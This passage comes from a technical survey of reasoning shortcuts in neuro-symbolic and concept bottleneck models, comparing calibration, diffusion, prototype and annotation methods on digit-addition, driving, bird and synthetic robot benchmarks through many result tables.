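| Joint, ordinary | 100 | 54 | 0.45 | 100 | 69 | 0.30 |
| Joint, uniform | 100 | 46 | 0.07 | 100 | 76 | 0.01 |
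| Sequential, ordinary | 100 | 45 | 0.55 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, uniform | 100 | 51 | 0.10 | 100 | 89 | 0.15 |

With the ordinary loss, even the flexible extractors were overconfident on XOR. The uniform loss corrected most of this, but on the task without shortcuts it lowered the sequential extractor's concept accuracy from 100 to 89 per cent. This happened because the label 1 fits three states in that task, and the loss rewards an even split between them for each example, although the examples together determine both digits.

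None of the methods got much more than half of the XOR concepts right on average. Calibration can't raise this accuracy, because the labels fit both readings of the concepts equally well. It can only keep the model from being overconfident in one of them.

### Diffusion over concepts

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeSyDM, a model that combines flexibility with the convenience of independent predictions. Every concept starts hidden. At each step, a network uses the image and the concepts revealed so far to predict each hidden concept independently, then reveals some of them, until none is hidden.

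For two different digits in XOR, the model can reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Once that bit is known, the network can predict the opposite value for the second with certainty, so the model produces 01 half the time and 10 half the time. The model has to reveal the bits in separate steps, because two bits revealed together would again be independent.

The true concepts aren't available during training, so the model samples concept states that fit the correct label and hides concepts from those instead. The loss has three parts. One trains the network to restore the hidden concepts, another trains it to predict the label through the rule, and the third rewards the sampler for covering all the states that fit the label. Exact sampling can be computationally infeasible when the rule is complicated, so van Krieken and colleagues developed approximations. They report strong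 calibration and the best accuracy among neuro-symbolic predictors on tasks that include path planning and rule-based driving.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) compares methods on a small task in which models learn to sort the digits 0 to 5 into three groups: 0 alone, 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 and 5. The labels identify 0 but leave the other five digits ambiguous. The paper's own method, orbit-averaging, averages one trained model's predictions over every renaming of the digits that preserves the label.

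| Method | Label accuracy | ECE on the 0 | ECE on ambiguous digits | Entropy on ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 | 0.05 |
| Orbit-averaging | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.94 |
| Uniform loss | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| NeSyDM, 4 passes through the data | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.96 |
| NeSyDM, 40 passes | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
| Bears, moderate reward | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 | 0.91 |
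| Bears, strong reward | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.185 | 1.65 |

If the five ambiguous digits are equally common, an even split within each group gives an average entropy of 0.94. NeSyDM and bears with a moderate reward both came close to this value. With a strong reward, bears reached 1.65, so its members were also disagreeing about things the labels determine, and label accuracy collapsed. NeSyDM was less reliable on an XOR task, failing in 2 of 20 runs.

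Orbit-averaging had the lowest error on the ambiguous digits, but it received the list of permitted renamings in advance, and that list already shows which digits are ambiguous. The method also misses shortcuts that come from gaps in the training data. When one network reads each digit separately, no renaming of the digits preserves every sum, so averaging over the rule's symmetries would miss all 59 shortcuts in the two-sum example.

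### Swapping detectors and heads

The methods so far assume a fixed rule. For CBMs that learn their own rule, *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) proposes training several models independently, then connecting one model's concept detector to another's classification head, the layer that computes the label. If both parts use the concepts as named, the combined model should work about as well as the originals.

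They used the same bird dataset as Koh and colleagues, and a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes. They trained each CBM's detector and head together, with a weight that set how much concept errors counted. The table gives percentages averaged over five models per setting.

| Data | Weight on concept errors | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another head | Agreement with concept annotations |
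|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 95.7 |
| Shapes | 1 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 |
| Shapes | 0.1 | 100 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| Shapes | 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

On the birds, swapping lowered accuracy by only 0.49 points on average, and by less than one point for each of the five detectors. One detector was weaker than the others with every head, including its own. On the shapes, reducing the weight barely affected ordinary accuracy but brought swapped accuracy down to about 20 per cent, the level expected from guessing among five classes. Each detector and its head had learned an encoding specific to that pair, so the head could predict labels from its own detector's scores but not from another detector's scores or even from the true concepts, which gave only 23 per cent correct labels at the lowest weight.

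The concept agreement of 51.6 per cent is lower than the 60 per cent that a detector would achieve by always answering "absent". Each image shows one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions, so four of the ten concepts are present and the other six are absent.

A drop after swapping can have several causes. Two CBMs that learned the correct concepts under different names would also fail when swapped, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suspect that each run learned its own permutation of the concepts. Matching the two detectors' outputs before the swap would show how much of the drop comes from renaming. Leakage could also cause a drop if a head relies on extra information in its own detector's scores.

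They also trained one detector with five heads at once, randomly setting a fifth of the scores to zero for each head. At a weight of 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26 to 49 per cent. Agreement with the annotations rose only from 57 to 62 per cent, so the parts became more interchangeable but the concepts were not much more accurate.

Like agreement between models, a successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut, since two CBMs that share one can have interchangeable parts. The test can't reveal anything for predictors with a fixed rule. They all have the same head, so any detector that fits the labels will work in any of them.

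Disagreement among detectors can also flag individual images. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, five bird detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Their average is 0.52, which could also result from every detector being unsure. To distinguish the two cases, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez subtract the average entropy of the individual detectors from the entropy of the average. The result is 0.47, out of a possible 0.69 for two-valued concepts, so most of the uncertainty is disagreement. The model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird. Across the test set, the model was wrong more often on images with more disagreement about the label, with a rank correlation of −0.46 between disagreement and correctness. However, these detectors were trained with full concept annotations, so their disagreements probably reflect ordinary recognition errors rather than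 concepts that the task left ambiguous.

### Where OOD detection helps

OOD detection checks whether an input differs from the training data, but a reasoning shortcut can make a model assign the wrong concepts even to training inputs. If a model calls every pedestrian a red light, a new photograph of a pedestrian on an empty road may closely resemble thousands of training images. An OOD detector is then unlikely to flag it, even though the model predicts the wrong concept.

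Unseen states are easier to detect if the detector examines the whole image. It might then flag a 4 and a 2 that are each familiar but never appeared together in training. But it would also flag the pair when the model reads both digits correctly and gets the sum right.

A common detector flags inputs on which the model has low confidence in its label. The MNIST-Half results suggest that this would fail for a single predictor. Almost all of its labels on unseen sums were wrong, so its label ECE on those sums is close to its average confidence. For DeepProbLog, that confidence is about 0.92, close to its confidence on familiar sums. With bears, confidence on unseen sums falls to about 0.4 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which would make many of these sums distinguishable from familiar ones. For Semantic Loss, it stays at about 0.75. We derived these estimates from averages, so they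 do not show how many unseen sums a given threshold would catch.

A detector could instead record every concept state that the model predicts in training and flag any new one. This needs no annotations and can work even when the concepts are wrong. In the two-sum example, the shortcut maps the training pairs to (3, 6) and (1, 4), and it maps the unseen pair (4, 2) to (3, 4), which is a new combination. More generally, if the concept assignment never maps two states to the same prediction, every unseen state produces a prediction that did not occur in training.

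This check fails under concept collapse. The three-digit shortcut in MNIST-EvenOdd reads both 0 and 1 as 3, so it reads the unseen pair (0, 1) as (3, 3), which it also predicts for the training pair (0, 6). The detector therefore doesn't flag the pair as new, and the model answers 6 instead of 1. By our count, the model maps 48 of the 84 unseen pairs to states it also predicts for training pairs, and it gets the sum wrong for all 48.

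## How much concept supervision removes shortcuts

A concept annotation can show which interpretation of a concept is right, while disagreement between models can only show that the concept is uncertain. If a person marks an image as "pedestrian only", an extractor that predicts "red light only" makes a training error, even though both states lead to the action "stop".

### What one annotation rules out

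Annotating a concept state g adds the condition α(g) = g, so only one prediction remains possible for that state. Marconato and colleagues extended their count of fitting assignments to include such annotations. Suppose an unrestricted extractor trains on every state, and people annotate ν of the n states that share a label. The number of fitting assignments is then

∏ n^(n − ν), with the product taken over all labels.

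If the model must also reconstruct its input from the concepts, it cannot give two states the same prediction, and the count falls to ∏ (n − ν)!. The table applies both formulas to the driving task, where three states mean "stop".

| Annotated states | Fitting assignments | With perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 |
| Pedestrian only | 9 | 2 |
| Pedestrian only, red light only | 3 | 1 |
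| All three "stop" states | 1 | 1 |

"Neither" needs no annotation because it is the only state that means "go". Without reconstruction, each of the three "stop" states needs one, since the extractor could merge an unannotated state with another "stop" state. The formulas also assume that the extractor treats all images of a state alike. A network that memorised one annotated photograph of a pedestrian could still misread the others.

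### Why full coverage is expensive

With k yes-or-no concepts, there are 2^k states, and annotating one does not constrain how an unrestricted extractor handles the others. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA allow 2,097,152 states, though some are impossible, such as a clear road with an obstacle on it. The dataset has only about 16,000 training frames, so annotating every frame would cover less than 1 per cent of the combinations. Marconato and colleagues point out that an expressive extractor can fit all these annotations and still be right elsewhere only by luck. CBMs trained on full annotations can also fail when familiar attributes appear in new combinations.

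A factorised extractor, which uses one network to read each digit separately, needs far fewer annotations. It takes at most one for each of the ten digits to cover all 100 pairs, provided that the network treats all images of a digit alike. The rule can reduce the number further. In the two-sum example, 60 readings fit 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Annotating the 4 also determines the 5, which leaves six readings, and annotating the 3 then determines the 2.

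Concept supervision has its greatest advantage over label supervision on XOR. When one network reads both bits, a single annotated 0 is enough to distinguish the correct reading from the reversed one, which no number of correct XOR labels can do.

### Annotating two digits out of ten

Marconato and colleagues tested partial annotation in 2023 on MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task with 16 training pairs and a factorised extractor. Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the experiment in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) and, as in the original, annotated every image of a 4 or a 9.

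In theory, these annotations remove every shortcut, leaving only the correct one of the 36 readings that fit the training sums. Once the network reads 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 determines the 6, and 0 + 6 = 6 then determines the 0. Similarly, 4 + 8 = 12 determines the 8, and 2 + 8 = 10 then determines the 2. Among the odd digits, the 9 determines the 1 through 9 + 1 and the 3 through 9 + 3, which then determine the 5 through 5 + 1 and the 7 through 7 + 3.

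The table shows the 2023 results as F1 scores averaged over ten runs. Each pair gives the label score first, then the concept score.

| Added to the label loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.851 / 0.001 | 0.993 / 0.002 | 0.981 / 0.003 |
| Annotations | 0.849 / 0.001 | 0.993 / 0.215 | 0.981 / 0.002 |
| Annotations and reconstruction | 0.840 / 0.019 | 0.993 / 0.615 | 0.981 / 0.002 |
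| Annotations and entropy penalty | 0.919 / 0.880 | 0.994 / 0.415 | 0.982 / 0.986 |
| All three | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.995 / 0.472 | 0.981 / 0.985 |

Annotations alone did almost nothing for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. A model that read only the 4s and 9s correctly, and never mistook other digits for them, would have a concept score of 0.2. These two scored near zero, so they had not learned even the annotated digits. The theorem doesn't apply to them because it assumes that training fits both the labels and the annotations. The annotations may have had too little weight in the loss. Marconato and colleagues chose their settings by label performance, which gives no reason to increase that weight.

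Semantic Loss scored 0.215, about what we would expect if it had learned only the two annotated digits. It predicts labels with a separate trained layer, so it can get the labels right without identifying the other digits correctly.

The entropy penalty made the annotations effective for the other two methods. Of the 36 readings, only two use all ten digits: the correct one and one that swaps 0 with 5, 2 with 7, 4 with 9, 6 with 1 and 8 with 3. The penalty discourages the other 34, and annotating a 4 or 9 then rules out the swapped reading. Andolfi and Giunchiglia obtained similar results when combining the penalty with annotations, with concept scores of 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only 0.31 for Semantic Loss.

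### Prototypes from one example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method uses fewer annotations and builds them into the extractor. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which we can picture as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average embedding of its labelled examples. For a new image with embedding z, the probability of concept c depends on the squared distance to each prototype m:

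p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²), summed over all competing concepts c′.

Prototypes change how the rule affects training. In one example, an image of a dog lies near the "dog" prototype, and the rule links each animal to a class such as mammal. With prototypes, the size of the rule's error signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and almost zero for "shark". In an ordinary network, it is about 1.0 for each. Prototypes therefore favour corrections that match the image's appearance, while an ordinary network can satisfy the rule by moving towards any animal.

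The researchers labelled one image per concept class, or ten images for MNIST-EvenOdd and nine for Kand-Logic. As a control, they pre-trained ordinary extractors on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table gives concept F1 scores.

| Predictor | Addition: no annotations | Addition: pre-training | Addition: prototypes | Kand-Logic: no annotations | Kand-Logic: pre-training | Kand-Logic: prototypes |
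|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The prototypes made a large difference on addition, but on Kand-Logic ordinary pre-training worked nearly as well. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute this to how uniform the shapes and colours look. A red square in one picture closely resembles a red square in any other, so a few examples are enough for either method.

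They also prove that, under certain conditions, one labelled example per concept reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as annotating every image in which that concept occurs. The main condition is that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. One labelled 4 is then enough to label the whole group. But if 4s with an open top and 4s with a closed top form separate groups, labelling an open 4 doesn't determine the label of the closed ones, which the network could place near the 9s. Training on the rule also moves the embeddings, so groups that start well separated may not stay that way.

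On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two had none. The method requires labels for at least two of the three colours and two of the three shapes, so at most one colour and one shape can be missing. A network that distinguished all three values could identify the missing one by elimination, so the low scores suggest that it often did not distinguish them.

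### Soft grounding with one labelled image per digit

Prototypes still need a loss function that encodes the rule, and developers have to write a new one for each task. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, replace it with a search over concept states:

1. Before training, a program generates a store of concept states that are possible under the rule.
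2. For each training example, the method selects several states that give the correct label.
3. It scores each state by how well it matches the prototypes, which come from one labelled image per concept and altered copies of that image.
4. It occasionally replaces a state with another that fits the same label, and is more likely to do so if the new state has a higher score.
5. It trains the network towards an average of the selected states, weighted by their scores.

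They compared this with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes and with an earlier soft-grounding method that uses no labelled images. One task was to decide whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board of handwritten digits is valid. The addition test used only unseen pairs of one even and one odd digit. The table gives accuracies in per cent over ten runs.

| Method | Addition: digits | Addition: sums | Sudoku: digits | Sudoku: boards | Kand-Logic: concepts | Kand-Logic: scenes |
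|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding without annotations | 27 | 5 | 32 | 76 | not tested | not tested |
| Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85 | 74 | 99 | 91 | 91 | 84 |
| Soft grounding with prototypes | 96 | 93 | 99 | 90 | 90 | 82 |

On addition, the sum scores are close to what we would expect from the digit scores. If errors are independent, a network that reads 96.4 per cent of digits correctly gets both digits right in 93 per cent of pairs. Label accuracy on unseen pairs was therefore a good indicator of concept accuracy in this test.

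In Sudoku with four digits, renaming the digits never changes whether a board is valid, so 24 namings fit the labels equally well. A random naming gets a quarter of the digits right on average. Without annotations, soft grounding classified 76 per cent of the boards correctly but got 32 per cent of the digits right, not far above chance. One labelled image of each digit is enough to choose among the 24 namings.

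Galván-López and colleagues also tested their method on Sudoku with parts removed. Without prototypes to guide the search, digit accuracy was still 90 per cent. This version must have learned from the labelled images in another way, because a model without any digit annotations could not reliably name the digits. The researchers call the prototypes the most important part, but digit accuracy fell further, to 73 per cent, when they kept only one candidate state.

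Results for the older prototype method show how much the effect of a few annotations can depend on the details of training. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98 per cent concept accuracy on addition, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Galván-López and colleagues got 85 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and attribute the spread to runs that collapsed into shortcuts.

### From 1 to 100 per cent of images

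*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) varies the share of images with concept annotations in CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-generated scenes. The network separates a scene into objects, predicts each object's properties and reconstructs the image. It learns from reconstruction on all images and from the annotations on those that have them.

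The network never trains on task labels, so it cannot learn a reasoning shortcut from them. The experiment measures how much annotation the network needs to learn the concepts. The first four columns of scores are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column estimates how often the network gets all four properties right, assuming its errors on them are independent.

| Annotated images | Shape | Colour | Size | Material | All four (estimate) |
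|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71 | 22 | 88 | 84 | 11 |
| 5% | 81 | 44 | 96 | 90 | 31 |
| 15% | 84 | 79 | 97 | 94 | 61 |
| 25% | 84 | 82 | 98 | 94 | 63 |
| 50% | 86 | 88 | 98 | 95 | 71 |
| 75% | 89 | 89 | 98 | 96 | 75 |
| 100% | 93 | 91 | 99 | 97 | 81 |

Most of the improvement came before 15 per cent of the images were annotated, but the amount needed varied by concept. With 1 per cent annotated, the model predicted size with 88 per cent accuracy, while its accuracy on colour was not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among CLEVR's eight colours. That 1 per cent is 700 images with up to ten objects each, so it probably includes thousands of annotated objects. The prototype experiment on Kand-Logic used nine examples, although its shapes are much simpler.

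Tiwari and colleagues then gave the predicted concepts to Popper, a program that searches for a logical rule that explains labelled scenes. Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" even with 1 per cent of the annotations, when colour accuracy was only 22 per cent. It needed about 25 per cent of the annotations to find a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, and 75 per cent for a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube. Finding the right rule is weak evidence that the concepts are accurate. With 15 per cent of the annotations, Popper had a perfect F1 on three of five rules, although about a fifth of the colours were wrong. The score probably reflects whether Popper found the correct rule, because applying that rule to the predicted concepts would have mislabelled some scenes.

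### Adding tasks or changing the rule

Training on several tasks is an alternative when labels for additional tasks are easier to get than concept annotations. This worked in the earlier experiment with sums and products, but how much another task helps depends on which concepts its labels distinguish.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the two-sum example and a second label that shows whether the first digit is greater than the second. A direct count gives 15 possible readings with this label, down from 60. One of the remaining shortcuts reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. They write that using the product as the second label instead leaves only the correct reading, but the earlier count gives four. Using both the product and the comparison leaves only the correct one.

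A developer can also add constraints to the rule, such as that red and green lights are never on together. A model then can't report a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one, unless it also fails to detect the green light. An unrestricted extractor can make both errors and still output "stop". In other tasks, there is no constraint to add. The rule of addition, for example, is already complete, and changing it would change the task.

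### Methods without additional labels

Other methods need neither concept annotations nor labels for another task. Each excludes some shortcuts, at least in the ideal case, but leaves others.

| Method | What it is meant to exclude | A shortcut it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Different states with the same prediction | Swapping pedestrians and red lights |
| Contrastive learning | Merging images that look different | Any one-to-one swap of names |
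| Entropy penalty | Using only a few concept values | The five digit swaps in MNIST-EvenOdd |
| Smoothing | Complete certainty in a wrong state | Giving the wrong state 0.8 and the right one 0.2 |
| Abduction | Concept states that contradict the label | A wrong state that gives the correct label |
| Factorised extractor | Errors that depend on the combination of objects | Reversing both bits in XOR |

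The five swaps between digits also show that reconstruction and contrastive learning can fail to remove shortcuts. Each digit still has a distinct name, so no information is lost, and all ten names remain in use. The training sums are correct, but the model reads the unseen pair (0, 1) as (5, 6) and answers 11 instead of 1.

Marconato and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction rules out merged states if the model keeps concepts separate from style. The parity experiment did not enforce this separation. They also note that reconstruction is difficult for complex inputs.

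The entropy penalty has no comparable guarantee, and it favours equally common values, which can conflict with the data. If pedestrians appear in only 5 per cent of street scenes, the penalty rewards a model for reporting them in half of the scenes. It can also fail to spread the predictions. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiment, DeepProbLog still had a collapse of 0.70 with the penalty.

Smoothing keeps the extractor from becoming too certain. Yang and colleagues proved that this limits the gap between concept risk and label risk, but part of the benefit comes from how they measure risk. If the extractor always gives the true state a probability of at least 0.01, the logarithmic penalty cannot exceed about 4.6, even if the extractor ranks a wrong state first every time. Smoothing would therefore make mistakes less confident, but not necessarily less frequent.

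Abductive learning can reinforce a mistake because it favors states close to the current prediction. If the model already misclassifies a pedestrian as a red light, "red light only" fits "stop", so the mistake goes uncorrected. Yang and colleagues found a lower risk when the distance was always zero, which removed the preference for nearby states. But Marconato and colleagues point out that abduction still doesn't guarantee finding the true state.

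Factorised extractors have the strongest results of the six, at least when the training data are complete, but they need inputs that divide naturally into separate objects, such as digits.

### Why driving scenes remain difficult

Concept annotations helped less on BDD-OIA than on digits and shapes. The table gives the 2023 results for DeepProbLog as F1 scores averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
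|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Concept annotations only | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Action labels and concept annotations | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Action labels, concept annotations and entropy penalty | 0.683 | 0.617 |

Concept annotations removed most of the measurable gap. The concept score was as high with both kinds of supervision as with concept annotations alone, so the remaining errors are probably not all shortcuts. The network has trouble recognising the concepts even when it trains on them directly.

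Some of the annotations are also poor. Marconato and colleagues found many frames labelled "turn left" in which annotators had marked the concepts needed for that action as absent. A model that reproduces these annotations cannot derive the correct action from the rule. The predicted concepts for this action still collapsed after training on the annotations.

This conflict may help explain why annotations reduced the action score from 0.714 to 0.682. A developer choosing between the two models by action score would pick the one with worse concepts. Another model, CBM-AUC, scored 0.708 on actions and 0.621 on concepts. It learns extra concepts without annotations and uses a linear layer instead of the fixed rule, so it can partly make up for missing or unreliable concepts.

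Prototypes did not solve the problem either. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 frames with all 21 concepts. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.15, while collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The model therefore used many more concept states, but most of its predictions were still poor. (Its starting score of 0.08 is far below the 0.394 from 2023, so the two papers' concept scores are not directly comparable.)

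The condition behind the prototype guarantee is doubtful for this dataset. Handwritten 4s resemble each other, but obstacles can be parked cars, cyclists or roadworks, and they may occupy a small part of the frame. A set of 126 frames may also contain few examples of a rare concept, since a concept that occurs in 1 per cent of frames would appear about once.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list ten strategies against shortcuts. Researchers have tried four of them (concept supervision, prototypes, abduction and entropy) on BDD-OIA, and none prevented all shortcuts. The overview lists the other six as untested on this dataset.

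### Annotations from vision-language models

Developers can reduce the cost of annotation by using a large pre-trained model to label the images. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can answer a question such as "Is there a pedestrian in this picture?" for thousands of frames. The overview warns that this can add substantial noise, citing Debole and colleagues (2025), and that such models can get even basic concepts wrong, citing Wüst and colleagues (2025). It gives no error rates for either problem, and newer models may perform differently, so a developer would have to measure the error rate on a sample of the intended images.

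Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how the errors are distributed. More annotations can compensate for random errors. Suppose an annotator mislabels 20 per cent of digit images at random, and the developer names each group of similar images by majority vote. With five annotated images per digit, the majority is wrong for at most about 6 per cent of digits. With 15 images, the figure falls to about 0.4 per cent.

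More concept annotations can't compensate for consistent annotation errors. If the annotator labels every cyclist as a pedestrian, each additional annotation trains the extractor to make the same mistake. The mistake may not show up in the action labels, because the vehicle has to stop for both. Using several vision-language models as annotators helps only if they make different mistakes.

Errors also accumulate across concepts. With 21 concepts per frame and an independent error rate of 5 per cent for each, only about 34 per cent of frames would have a fully correct annotation. Human annotators make mistakes too, as in the "turn left" frames. A small, carefully checked set can provide images for measuring a vision-language model's errors and labelled examples for prototypes, but the developer should use different images for each purpose.

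## Concept-supervised models on unseen attribute combinations

A concept detector can learn to use the wrong visual cue even if every training image is annotated correctly. Suppose every training bird with a hooked beak has striped wings, and every one with a straight beak has plain wings. A detector for striped wings can then use either the wings or the beak, because both cues match all the annotations. The two cues give different answers only for combinations missing from the training set, such as a hooked beak with plain wings.

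### Attributes that occur together

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives the example of a fruit dataset with cherries but no strawberries. "Red fruit" and "circular fruit" then apply to the same images, so a model can't learn to tell them apart. The paper also proves that when a concept is correlated with enough others, a predictor can rely on a subset of those others and still have low error.

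In the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used, all images of a species have the same 112 attribute values, so the 200 species supply at most 200 of about 5 × 10³³ possible concept states. This makes it easy for a network to recognise the species and output its list of attributes without using any visual information from the wings. Annotating more photographs of the same species would not prevent this.

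A detector can learn to read the wrong concept even when the correlation between two concepts is imperfect. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts are each present in half of the images, and their correlation is r. By our calculation, they agree in (1 + r)/2 of the images, which is also the accuracy of a detector that reads the wrong one. At a correlation of 0.5, this detector is right only 75 per cent of the time, so its errors provide a strong training signal to correct it. At 0.9, it is right 95 per cent of the time, so the signal is weaker.

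*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found a similar pattern for methods that extract known concepts from a network. Trained classifiers called probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts exceeded 0.5, then did worse. Another method, SSAE, maintained its performance even at a correlation of 1.

A model can even score higher on an ordinary concept test by predicting one concept from another. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) varied how often the colour of a handwritten digit matched its value. It tested a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The model's concept accuracy rose with the correlation between colour and digit, because it could predict the digit from the colour. This helps only if new images have the same correlation.

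### Birds with one attribute replaced

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CBMs trained on the bird dataset recognise an attribute on a species that doesn't normally have it. Its generated images show known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

Given that description alone, an image generator tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird that the generator can more easily draw with a yellow crown. At each step, their method averages the two predictions where they are similar and keeps them separate where they differ. It gradually weakens this link between the images, and the researchers discard the second image at the end.

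The benchmark began with 500 images made for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute. For each combination, a vision-language model then selected the 50 images in which it most confidently recognised the new attribute. After people made further checks, the benchmark contained 38,400 images, covering 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 attributes.

The table gives the main results in per cent. The CBMs had learned 17 of the 32 attributes, so the first column covers only those 17. The last column gives accuracy on real photographs for attributes that the benchmark uses.

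| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the replaced one | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, parts trained separately | 40.8 | 48.4 | 95.9 |
| CBM, parts trained together | 34.3 | 46.0 | 96.1 |
| CBM, separate network for each concept | 0.4 | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 12.8 | 77.9 |
| CBM, parts trained separately on individual image labels | 32.8 | 26.4 | 81.6 |
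| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | 79.4 |

The first two CBMs predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, one CBM predicted exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species they recognise.

The first and last columns measure different things because most attributes are absent from most birds. The third CBM almost never reported either attribute in the altered images, yet it had 78.3 per cent accuracy on real photographs. If it nearly always answered "absent" there too, about 22 per cent of the real labels must be "present". In that case, a CBM with 95.9 per cent accuracy must detect at least 81 per cent of the attributes that are present, so 40.8 per cent on the altered birds is a large drop. Because of the same imbalance, the 50 per cent chance level that Bader and colleagues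 use is too high for a model that mostly answers "absent".

The altered birds are also computer-generated, which may explain part of the drop. But an unfamiliar image style alone would not make a model predict the replaced attribute instead of the visible one. A separate bird classifier also recognised every trial image the generator made of the 33 species, so their general appearance was realistic enough for that task.

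Using individual image labels, which can differ between birds of the same species, roughly halved false reports of the replaced attribute, from 48.4 to 26.4 per cent, but the CBM also detected fewer of the new attributes. These labels are noisy. When the species list includes an attribute, annotations of individual photographs agree with it only 57.5 per cent of the time.

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar pre-trained models, which had to choose one value for each kind of attribute, such as one crown colour. The best model picked the new value for 46.8 per cent of the images, compared with 9.3 per cent by chance and 92.4 per cent for people. In all the published CLIP-type results, the models chose the replaced value at least 18 per cent of the time, about twice the chance rate. Broad training therefore helped, but these models still favoured familiar combinations.

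### Robots with unfamiliar feet

In the bird experiment, the correct concept values would have described the altered attribute. A benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* tests models when the list of concepts can't describe something new. Its images show two types of robots, Glorps and Drents. A program draws each robot from a list of body parts, so the true concepts and the labelling rule are known.

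The rule gives the most weight to whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are five pointy and five flat foot shapes. Training includes only six of the ten, while the test includes all ten equally often, so 40 per cent of the test robots have foot shapes that were not in training.

One CBM learned a general concept for whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. Another learned a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training images, as annotators might list them. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot shape, the correct label for all six concepts is "absent". This combination of labels never occurs in training, and it doesn't indicate whether the feet are pointy or flat.

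After the researchers corrected every concept, the CBM with the general concept correctly classified 93 per cent of robots with familiar feet and 91 per cent of those with unfamiliar feet. The CBM with six concepts for feet correctly classified 92 and 77 per cent, respectively.

The published rule lets us calculate the highest accuracy any model could reach with the listed concepts. This is about 77 per cent without foot shape and rises to 93 per cent when foot shape is included. The remaining errors depend on chance and on whether the robot has elbows, which neither concept list includes. The CBM with six foot concepts was therefore using its concepts about as well as possible, and correcting them could not have improved it much.

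A CEM might avoid this limit because its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each concept, can carry extra information through leakage. The researchers trained probes to tell pointy from flat feet using the six embeddings for feet. They trained one probe on robots with unfamiliar feet and another on robots with familiar feet, then tested both on unfamiliar feet. They also measured how much the foot shape changed the label predictor's score for "Glorp". The table shows results for four training runs, with accuracies in per cent.

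| Run | Probe trained on unfamiliar feet | Probe trained on familiar feet | Effect of foot shape on score, familiar | Effect of foot shape on score, unfamiliar | Label accuracy, familiar | Label accuracy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 90 | 83 |
| 2 | 99 | 58 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 91 | 74 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 90 | 74 |
| 4 | 100 | 48 | 13.3 | 0.9 | 91 | 71 |

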